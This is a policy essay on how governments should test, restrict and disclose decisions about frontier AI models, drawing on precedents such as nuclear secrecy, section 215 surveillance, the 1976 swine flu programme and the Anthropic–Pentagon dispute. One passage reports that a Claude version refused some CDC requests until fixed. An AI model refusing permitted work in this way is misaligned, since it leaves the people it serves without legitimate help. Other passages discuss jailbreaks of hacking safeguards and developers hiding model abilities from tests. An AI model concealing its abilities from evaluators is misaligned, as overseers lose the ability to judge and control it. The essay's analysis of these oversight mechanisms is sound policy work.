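Only 45 of the 140 positive results are correct, so a model that fails this quite accurate test has about a 32% chance of being dangerous. False alarms outnumber correct ones because far more models are safe than dangerous. Negative results are much more reliable, with only 5 of 860 wrong.

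Officials can raise the 32% chance that a model that tests positive is dangerous by testing fewer safe models. If a compute threshold or an incident report narrowed the group until 30% of the models were dangerous, that chance would rise to 79%. This increase is the best argument for keeping a crude first filter.

They can also test again. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, two positive results mean an 81% chance of danger, while a positive followed by a negative brings the chance back down to 5%. Independence is hard to achieve, though. If both teams test the model on a simulated network with no defenders, both may overrate it, and the second result adds little information.

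### Why a short delay needs less evidence than a ban

How sure officials must be depends on what they plan to do. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and that permanently banning a model forfeits 40 units of benefit, whether or not it is dangerous. If release and a ban are the only choices, officials should ban a model when the chance that it is dangerous is above 40%. At 32%, they should release it, because the expected harm is 32 units, less than the 40 lost under a ban.

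Now add a third choice, which is to hold the model back for two weeks, at a cost of 2 units, and run the second test. If the result is positive, officials ban the model, and if it is negative, they release it. The expected loss falls to 19.5 units:

- 2 for the delay
- 14.3 for the ban, which costs 40 and follows in 36% of cases
- 3.2 for dangerous models that the second test misses

With these figures, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 10%, a quarter of the level that a ban requires. Officials who can impose a short delay therefore don't have to wait until they are nearly certain. But the advantage depends on the delay causing little loss. If the delay caused a loss of 15 units, the total would be 32.5, and releasing the model straight away would be slightly better.

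Delaying a model's launch usually does little harm. Recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people can already use does far more, so a recall needs stronger evidence than a delay of the same length. Nobody can recall an open model, so releasing one wrongly does more harm, and a delay is easier to justify.

The calculation also assumes that officials use the delay to run the second test and then decide. If they keep renewing the delay without running the test, it becomes a ban based on a 32% chance of danger.

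### Who can supply the evidence

Everyone able to test a frontier model has some interest in the result.

| Source | What it offers | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full access to the model, its safeguards and its usage records | Loses sales if the result is bad |
| CAISI | Civilian expertise and comparisons between companies | Needs developers' voluntary cooperation, and answers to the Commerce Secretary, who promotes the industry and signs export orders |
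| An intelligence agency, such as the NSA | Knowledge of real attacks and secret threats | Breaks into foreign systems itself, so it may want a strong model for its own use |
| A foreign institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Distance from American politics | Needs American companies' goodwill, and its own government wants access for British users |
| A paid auditor | Outside specialists who can see confidential material under contract | Wants the next contract from the company it is judging |

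Governments need the developer's evidence but should not rely on it alone. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many decided it did not. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that developers' expertise should inform the standards but argues that those who gain from weak oversight cannot write them. Most developers do not even accept jailbreak reports from outsiders through their official disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic now accepts reports of hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 but doesn't pay for them.

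A rival's evidence has the opposite bias, because it gains if officials withdraw the model. Amazon had mixed incentives in June, because it sells its own models but also has a large investment in Anthropic.

The NSA is the hardest source to check, because its director both helps set the secret threshold and applies it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. Another agency with security clearance could repeat some of the NSA's tests without revealing anything.

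Auditors' conflict of interest is the easiest to reduce. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top marks to risky mortgage securities whose issuers were paying for the ratings. If a regulator assigned the auditor and collected the fee from the developer, the auditor could write a harsh report without losing its next job. Some laws already require audits of AI developers, though they differ in who chooses the auditor.

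Every tester has interests, but officials can choose two whose interests differ. If the developer and the NSA agree that a model is safe, or that it is dangerous, their agreement is stronger evidence than two reports from the same side. Different testers are also less likely to make the same mistake, and the second test in the calculation depends on that. Who produced the evidence matters least when others can reproduce it. Anthropic had an obvious motive to show that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but anyone with the report and a GPT-5.5 subscription could check.

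### The 1976 swine flu programme

In early 1976 a new influenza virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It infected up to 230 soldiers, made 13 seriously ill and killed one. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Vaccine makers needed months to prepare for the following winter, so officials had to decide what to do before they knew whether the virus would spread widely. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

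Vaccination began on 1 October, and about 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. No pandemic came, but doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis, among people who had recently been vaccinated. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Investigators eventually counted 532 such cases, 32 of them fatal, and estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it.

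Joseph Califano, the health secretary in the next administration, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at anywhere from 2% to 20%, but that nobody had given the president these estimates. They also thought that officials had committed to too much too early. Only production was urgent in March, so the government could have made and stored the vaccine, then decided in the autumn whether to use it.

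Neustadt and Fineberg's most useful lesson is that officials should decide at the start what would make them stop or reconsider. In the summer of 1976 there was no sign that swine flu was spreading, but no one had decided beforehand how many months without spread would be enough to change the vaccination programme. By then the president had staked his reputation on the programme, and anyone who proposed stopping it would have had to argue that he had been wrong.

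David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control at the time, still defended the decision 30 years later, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. That is a good reason to have the vaccine made, but a much weaker one for going ahead with the injections in October, after a summer without the feared pandemic.

An official can separate the same two decisions for an AI model, first holding it back and then deciding whether to ban it. The first order can also list the findings that would end it, such as a negative second test, proof that models already on sale can do the same thing, or a fix that stops an outside team from repeating the jailbreak. Lutnick's first letter in June listed none, so Anthropic spent 18 days in talks without a published test it could pass.

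## What can be kept secret and what should be published

Lutnick could have told Anthropic in June which test result would end the order, and he could have done so without explaining how to get past Fable's safeguards. An intervention produces at least six kinds of information, and officials can publish some while protecting the others.

| Information | Invented example | Harm that publishing it could do |
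|---|---|---|
| The rule | A model that can take over a company network unaided must wait for review | Developers may aim just below the line |
| The test method | The practice network and the tasks that testers set | Developers can prepare a model for the test, so the results mean less |
| The technical finding | The wording of a jailbreak, or an unrepaired software flaw | Attackers can use it the same day |
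| The existence of a decision | The government has restricted a named model until 1 March | Attackers and thieves learn which model is worth their effort |
| The reasons | The model finds flaws that no tool on sale can find | They may reveal the finding, a trade secret or an intelligence source |
| Yearly totals | Officials reviewed 14 models and restricted two | Very little, unless a small number identifies a company |

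The technical finding is the most dangerous to publish, but usually only until the developer fixes the problem. A test method needs to stay secret for as long as testers use it. Secrecy also does harm, though people may not notice it for years. Governments have hidden different items on this list when dealing with nuclear weapons, surveillance, dangerous viruses and encryption.

### Nuclear information that is secret from its creation

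The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a whole subject secret instead of particular documents. Its category of "Restricted Data" covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing material such as plutonium, and on using that material for energy, unless officials have removed the data from the category. The law also applies to private citizens, so if a physicist works out a bomb design at home, the design is secret from the moment it exists. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

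*The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, tested the law in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance and little scientific training, had spent six months figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check his article for accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. When the editors refused, the government sued.

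In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. A later court could reverse a mistaken ban, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. He also saw no reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. This is a good argument for withholding a technical finding that is still secret.

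A researcher soon found evidence that the information might no longer be secret. Officials had declassified two weapons reports by mistake, and both were on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three key concepts in Morland's article. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still kept the ban in June. Warren ruled that the mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, though he could not tell whether foreign scientists had read them.

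The lawsuit also gave information away. Many guesses about the bomb were already in print, and by suing over this one the government suggested that it was right. Scientists at Argonne, a federal laboratory, complained to a senator that officials' sworn statements had confirmed the design. The Energy Department classified their letter, and a student newspaper printed it. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it. In September another newspaper published a description of the bomb by a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared in November. Experts still dispute whether any country has developed a hydrogen bomb since then, so nobody has shown that the article did harm.

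Congress left the law unchanged, but the Energy Department later applied it differently. From 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the stocks of weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and most of the classified research on one type of nuclear fusion. Steven Aftergood, in Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), calls this the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since 1945, but says its lasting effect was limited because O'Leary's successors behaved more like her predecessors. He concludes that the choice of leader matters more than the wording of the policy.

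Some of the wording in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) is still worth copying. Officials may not classify nuclear information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. They also may not classify new information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret. The regulation lists subjects presumed secret, such as detailed weapon designs, and subjects presumed public, such as the date and place of a test.

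Only the Energy Secretary or the deputy can classify something that a private person produced without a government contract, and must do so personally and in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, but need not reveal any details. Aftergood reports that the government last used this power in 2001. The rule shows that a government can announce a restriction on private work without revealing what it protects.

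### The secret reading of section 215

The nuclear law was at least public, so Morland's editors could read it and argue about it. For telephone surveillance, the government hid what the law meant.

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI seek court orders for "any tangible things", such as business records, that were relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which issued these orders, meets in secret and usually hears only the government. In May 2006 it accepted that telephone companies' records could be relevant in bulk, an interpretation few people would have guessed from reading the statute. The NSA had been collecting such records on the president's authority since 2001 and now did so under the court's orders. It gathered the number dialled, the time and the length of calls made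 by most Americans, but not what they said.

The court's orders lasted 90 days, and it renewed the programme 41 times. Congress also kept renewing section 215, most recently in May 2011. McNeal (2015) objects that the government argued for its interpretation in secret, the court adopted it in secret, and members of Congress debated the renewal without knowing about it. Some legislators did know, because the intelligence and judiciary committees received reports. In May 2011 one of them, Senator Ron Wyden, warned colleagues that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had interpreted the law, but he was not allowed to tell them what the interpretation was.

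Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders to *The Guardian*, which published it in June 2013. The following January, the government's own Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) that the programme did not fit the statute. The government argued that Congress had approved the secret interpretation by renewing the law. The board answered that accepting this argument would "undermine the public's ability to know what the law is" (quoted in Techdirt, 2014).

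In May 2015 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. A lower court had dismissed the challenge, so the government's reading of the law was at least arguable, but for seven years nobody outside the system had a chance to argue against it.

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a few weeks later. The telephone companies now kept the records, and the government needed the court's permission to search them. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the court must normally appoint an outside advocate with a security clearance, who can argue against the government. Officials must also review the court's major opinions for release and publish as much of them as they can, or at least a summary. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later found that the intelligence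 agencies were continuing to release older opinions too.

Section 215 had a sunset clause from the start, but the clause did little good while most legislators did not know what they were renewing. Once they knew, the 2015 deadline forced them to decide whether to renew, change or end it. A time limit on an AI restriction would have the same weakness if nobody outside the agency knew how officials had been using the restriction.

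The government had one good reason for secrecy here, because it was hard to publish the rule without revealing the method. Anyone who read that all telephone records were relevant would realise that the NSA was collecting them, and a terrorist might stop using the telephone. A rule about AI models is much easier to publish without revealing the method, because a developer who learns that strong hacking ability triggers a review learns nothing about how the NSA measures that ability.

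### Bird flu experiments and a closed review

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked its biosecurity advisory board whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish the results.

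In December the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would send the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to watch for the same mutations in wild birds. But it had no system for doing this, and export rules and freedom-of-information law made one hard to set up quickly. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

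The board's first plan was reasonable, because a health agency needs to know the mutations and most readers do not. It failed partly because nobody had set up the confidential channel beforehand. The board also got involved very late, after the teams had finished the work and sent it to journals.

The government then moved its reviews to an earlier stage. Under a framework adopted in 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services would not fund certain experiments that might make a dangerous virus worse until a panel in the department had reviewed them. The panel worked in private, and when it approved new flu experiments by both teams in 2018, the public found out only when *Science* reported it in February 2019. The department would not release the panel's reviews because they contained confidential details from grant applications.

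Two public health researchers, Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, objected that outsiders could not find out who had decided or why. The panel may have decided correctly, but it kept far more secret than the grant applications. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department share more non-sensitive information about its reviews, including the reviewers' expertise. The White House issued a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

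### Encryption limits that anyone could read

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

In the 1990s the US government wanted to stop foreigners from getting encryption that the NSA could not break. From 1992 certain products with keys of up to 40 bits could get quick approval, and in the second half of the decade the government raised the usual limit to 56 bits. Exporters knew these limits, but the NSA's ability to break codes stayed secret. De Mooy offers this as a model for frontier AI, in which companies would know from a public limit when they have a duty, but the methods for assessing their products would be classified.

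Companies could plan around the limits. Browser makers, for instance, sold a version with strong encryption at home and a 40-bit version abroad. Companies can also plan around most other export controls. The Commerce Department's list has more than 3,000 entries, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and an exporter can look up a product before making it.

Because the limits were public, outsiders could also show that they were out of date. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. These demonstrations helped critics argue that the rules left ordinary users exposed, and the government dropped most of the limits in 2000. The old rules were still doing damage in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted export-grade keys,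 which attackers could exploit.

A public limit for AI would be harder to define than one for encryption keys, because anyone can count the bits in a key, but testers can disagree about how well a model hacks. Officials would have to describe the ability in words, explain roughly how they measure it, and update the limit frequently.

### A layered scheme

These cases suggest giving different people different parts of the information, at different times.

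| Who receives it | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | The threshold, the procedure and the office that decides | Before officials use the power |
| Everyone | A notice of each restriction, with its legal basis, the general danger and an end date | Within a day or two |
| The company | The reasons, and the finding about its own model | With the order |
| Cleared legislators and inspectors | All of it, including the test tasks and any intelligence | With the order |
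| Cleared judges | The same material | When someone challenges the order |
| Everyone | The finding, fuller reasons and retired test tasks | After a fix, or on a date set in advance |
| Everyone | Totals of reviews, restrictions and their length | Every year |

The threshold and procedure come first because hiding them did the most damage in the section 215 case, and publishing them worked fairly well for encryption. The White House has instead kept them secret in its August framework. Democrats have also withheld such information. The Institute for Law & AI noted that the Commerce Department under President Biden began demanding safety test results by January 2024 without at first publishing the details of what companies had to report.

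The public notice follows the nuclear rule. On 12 June the Commerce Department could have posted a one-page notice saying that it had restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export regulations, that it was worried about a reported way to bypass their safeguards against hacking, that CAISI was testing the bypass, and that the order would end in 14 days unless the department renewed it. None of this would have helped an attacker repeat Amazon's experiment. Customers would have known how long they might have to wait, and Congress would have known which office to question.

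The company needs more detail than the public does, because it has to fix the problem. Giving it the finding carries little risk, because it already has the model and has good reason to keep the flaw secret. But officials may have to summarise intelligence about a foreign spy so that the company does not learn the source.

A delayed release needs a set date, because without one it tends not to happen. The Energy Department reviews its nuclear classification guides at least every five years, which would be too slow for AI because a model would be obsolete by then. Security researchers set much shorter deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to repair one before it publishes the details. With a similar default for AI, officials would have to give a reason for keeping a finding secret past the deadline, so it would not stay secret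 just because nobody had reviewed it.

Publishing yearly totals has almost no downside, yet agencies resist it. When Congress debated the successor to the NSA's telephone programme, the agency insisted that it was valuable but would not say whether it had helped to discover or disrupt a single threat, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Testimony in Support of Increased Transparency and Reform of FISA Surveillance*. For AI reviews, De Mooy wants the number of models, the length of each review and the outcomes published every year. If the reviewing agency failed to publish them, it would have to tell an inspector general or Congress, and after repeated failures the whole power would go back to Congress for renewal.

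### Making cleared oversight work

Some information has to stay classified, so the public must rely on people with clearances to check it. The Justice Department, the NSA's own lawyers, an inspector general, a court and several congressional committees all had a role in overseeing the NSA's section 215 phone-records programme, but it still ran for about nine years on a reading of the law that an appeals court finally rejected. A scheme that depends on cleared overseers has to address why they did not stop that programme.

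One reason was that the judges heard only one side. The outside advocates introduced in 2015 are a partial remedy, because the court normally has to appoint one only when a case raises a new or significant legal question. Routine cases can go wrong too. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The judges had approved the applications without hearing from anyone who would have challenged the facts. Interventions in frontier models are rare, perhaps a few a year, so a court could appoint an advocate every time.

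The advocate should be independent, not the company's lawyer. In the *Progressive* case, the magazine's lawyers obtained clearances and attended the secret hearings, but they could not tell their clients what they had heard. An independent advocate has no client to withhold information from, and can also speak for people the company does not represent, such as its customers.

Overseers also need a way to speak publicly. Wyden knew about the programme but could only hint at it. The privacy board could say much more, because its members were able to read the classified opinions, watch a demonstration at the NSA and then publish an unclassified report. The agencies checked the report for secrets, but the board wrote that the resulting changes did not affect its analysis. For an AI restriction, an inspector could publish short answers to a few fixed questions, such as whether officials followed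 the published threshold and whether they tested the model before acting.

But the board could only do this because it had members. All its seats were empty from January 2008 until August 2012, while the telephone programme was in full operation, and its chairman took office only days before Snowden's leaks. It lost its quorum again in January 2025, after President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. If an oversight body can't work, the law could make the restriction it was meant to review expire sooner, which would give officials a reason to want the seats filled.

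### Public thresholds and gaming

Critics of public thresholds argue that developers will build models that stay just below them. They are partly right, because a threshold based on training compute is especially easy to avoid, and a company has a strong motive to stay below it when a review could delay its launch by weeks.

Keeping the threshold secret gives less protection against gaming than it seems to, because Executive Order 14409 allows officials to share it with developers. The companies best able to game the threshold may therefore be the first to learn it.

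Staying below a threshold can also be what the government wants. Browser makers who sold a version with 40-bit encryption abroad were obeying the export rule. If a developer removes a model's ability to break into networks so that it can skip a review, the public is safer. Gaming is harmful when a developer hides an ability instead. It cannot do this reliably without knowing the test tasks, which the government can keep secret. A developer that knows the threshold but not the tasks can only estimate how close its model is to it.

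De Mooy suggests a public threshold, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and a classified test for models that cross it. Officials could also give the classified test to some models just below the threshold. If they picked one in five at random, a developer that deliberately kept four models just below the threshold would have a 59% chance of having at least one tested (1 − 0.8⁴). If the penalty for hiding an ability is large enough, that risk isn't worth taking.

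If officials think publishing the exact pass mark would make cheating too easy, they could classify that number and publish the rest. A developer could still plan quite well with a description of the ability being tested, a few sample tasks and a promise to update them on a set date.

### Notices and attackers

Publishing a notice could also do harm by alerting attackers that a particular model has a weakness worth looking for. The *Progressive* lawsuit had this kind of effect. Until the government sued, a foreign scientist would have had trouble telling Morland's correct account from all the wrong ones.

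But in that case the government did much more than announce a restriction. Its experts filed detailed statements about a specific text, which let readers check the design. The nuclear rules now forbid people with access to the secrets from confirming or denying the accuracy of what they see in print. Officials who restrict an AI model could likewise announce the restriction but refuse to comment on anyone's theory about the jailbreak.

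The government often can't keep its decision secret. Millions of customers notice when a model disappears, as they did in June, and without an official explanation they get leaks and rumours. Publishing a notice also does little to help attackers once the developer has taken the model offline, because they can no longer use it. If the developer has not launched the model yet, attackers would have to steal it first.

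The objection is stronger when the model stays available while the developer works on a fix. Officials could then delay the notice for a few days, provided that they tell the cleared legislators and inspectors at once and publish the notice on a fixed date even if the fix is late. Open models are harder, because an early notice would help attackers for as long as the downloaded copies work. But it would also be the only warning that hospitals and banks get. Officials might therefore warn the organisations most at risk first, give them a short time to protect themselves, and then tell everyone. Everyone should be told because attackers may find the weakness on their own, and the remaining defenders cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of.

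## Keeping decisions out of party politics

Officials can announce a restriction openly and still aim it at an opponent. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut Anthropic off from government work in public posts that also attacked the company's politics. Publishing decisions lets outsiders see this kind of bias, but stopping it takes legal limits and a different way of making the decision.

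### Punishing critics, favouring allies and avoiding unpopular acts

Politicisation takes three forms. Officials can punish a critic, for example by recalling a company's model because the company's chief executive criticised the president. They can favour an ally by giving a supporter's company an exemption that its rivals cannot get. Or they can avoid an action that the evidence justifies, such as recalling a chatbot with 100 million users, because an election is three weeks away.

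Lawsuits mostly restrain officials from punishing companies, because a punished company knows what happened to it and can afford lawyers. A favoured company has no reason to complain, and its rivals may never hear about the favour. When officials do nothing, nobody has an order to challenge. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have also presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Preventing favours and inaction therefore depends mainly on how officials reach decisions.

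### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

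In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act.

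Amodei publicly refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

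Michael had also written the four-page memorandum that justified the label. The two sides disagree on almost every point in it.

| Point in dispute | The Pentagon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The two restrictions | A supplier may not limit lawful military operations | Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and surveillance law has not kept up with AI |
| Control of the model | Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | It cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it |
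| Role in operations | Anthropic wanted the military to call for permission in real time | It offered a way to make exceptions, and had never objected to a particular operation |
| Reason for the label | Restrictive terms, hostility in the press and a question about one operation had destroyed trust | Officials wanted to punish public criticism |

The Pentagon had some reason to worry that a model might refuse an order. In 2025 a version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic fixed the problem. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and any company's model can refuse. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can inspect. According to Anthropic's court filing, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing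 on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises, the Pentagon also changed its argument about control, now saying its real concern was that Anthropic could alter each new version before delivering it.

### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the case about section 3252, the military statute, along with the challenges to Trump's ban and the contractor boycott. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case about section 4713, the broader procurement statute.

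| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Lin temporarily blocks the section 3252 label and Trump's ban |
| 8 April | Washington | Three judges refuse to suspend the section 4713 exclusion during the case |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin strikes down the label, the ban and the boycott |
| 25 September | Washington | The same three judges uphold the section 4713 exclusion by 2 to 1 |

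In March Lin found that Anthropic would probably win on free speech, fair procedure and the limits of the statute, according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*. In August she ruled for the company on all three. To win on free speech, Anthropic had to show that officials acted against it because of what it had said. The government could still have defeated that claim by proving it would have done the same thing anyway.

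Lin concluded that it would not have. The Pentagon had granted the security clearance when the two restrictions were already in force. It kept negotiating after it applied the label, and it had threatened to use a law meant for essential suppliers. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's conduct "through the press" as increasing the risk. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and MeriTalk notes that she left it free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

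The Washington judges gave more weight to military judgement. In April they weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority thought it reasonable to exclude Anthropic after it refused the two uses, and it rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company met the statute's definition of a risk.

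The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because section 4713 doesn't require an adversary. The Pentagon also had a practical reason to do more than end its own contract, since other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military. That reason can justify removing Claude from military systems, but it doesn't explain why Trump's order also applied to the agency that regulates housing finance, or why Hegseth barred contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on civilian work. The courts do disagree outright about retaliation. Lin read the officials' posts as proof of motive, while the majority in Washington found no retaliation despite them.

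On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

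As of early December, the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic under section 4713 and has stopped using its tools. Other agencies and contractors are allowed to do business with Anthropic again, and some never stopped needing it. By April, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos, and White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on it. This makes it hard to believe that the government thought Anthropic would sabotage its computers.

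The government's supporters do not rely on the claim of sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Congress could settle part of the argument by statute. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a July version of the next defence bill would have barred the government from applying the label to an American company that merely declined contract terms.

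### When official pressure becomes unconstitutional

The Supreme Court set the main limit on this kind of pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA). She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of dealing with such groups.

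All nine justices held that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group, try to persuade others to avoid it and enforce the law against it, but she may not use her power over third parties to punish or suppress its views. Courts tell persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone, whether she has power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences.

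Hegseth's boycott resembles what Vullo allegedly did, because he used his power over military contractors to isolate a company he had just accused of "corporate virtue-signaling". The calls that led to the June shutdown of Fable 5 are a harder case. Officials plainly coerced the company by backing their demand with a legal order, but *Vullo* forbids only coercion aimed at speech. If officials were worried only about the jailbreak, a court would have to decide whether export law allowed the order. If they wanted to punish Anthropic for its politics or its choice of reviewer, the order would be unconstitutional even if export law allowed it.

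The doctrine is also weaker in practice than it sounds. In 2025 an appeals court threw out the NRA's claim for damages against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A month after deciding *Vullo*, the Supreme Court dismissed *Murthy v. Missouri*, a challenge to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies. The plaintiffs could not show that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. Customers who lose access to a model after an official privately phones the company would have the same difficulty, especially if the company says it acted voluntarily.

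For this reason some critics want AI law itself to limit what officials can do. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to penalise AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. Days before the June order, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the process. Such a statute would help most in cases that *Vullo* does not cover. It could require officials to log every request they make to a developer, so that a judge or an inspector could later see whether a voluntary change had followed a threat.

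### Two drug decisions in 2020

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came under heavy political pressure twice in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. It responded much better the second time, although the president and the head of the agency were the same.

In March 2020 Trump began to promote the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine as treatments. On 28 March the FDA authorised doctors to give certain hospital patients doses from the government's stockpile. An emergency authorisation requires only that a product "may be effective" and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The evidence was mainly laboratory experiments and reports on small numbers of patients.

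Rick Bright, who ran the federal office that had requested the hydroxychloroquine authorisation, later said that political appointees had pushed for much wider use and that the limit to hospitals was a compromise. FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn denied that political pressure had decided the matter. He had a reasonable case, since doctors could already prescribe the drug and had little else to offer.

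In early June a large British trial reported that 25.7% of patients given hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result ruled out any large benefit. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it. The agency deserves credit for reversing quickly, but because it had never stated how much evidence it would require for a Covid drug, nobody could tell whether it had applied its normal judgement in March or given in to the president.

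The FDA stated its requirements for vaccines before it saw any results. In June it said a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases. In the autumn it added that developers should have followed at least half of a trial's participants for two months after their last dose, because most serious side effects appear within that time. This made an authorisation before the election on 3 November almost impossible. Trump said the standard sounded political and the White House might not approve it. While the White House held up the formal document, the FDA put the two-month rule into briefing papers for its outside advisers and published them on 6 October. The White House cleared the document the same day.

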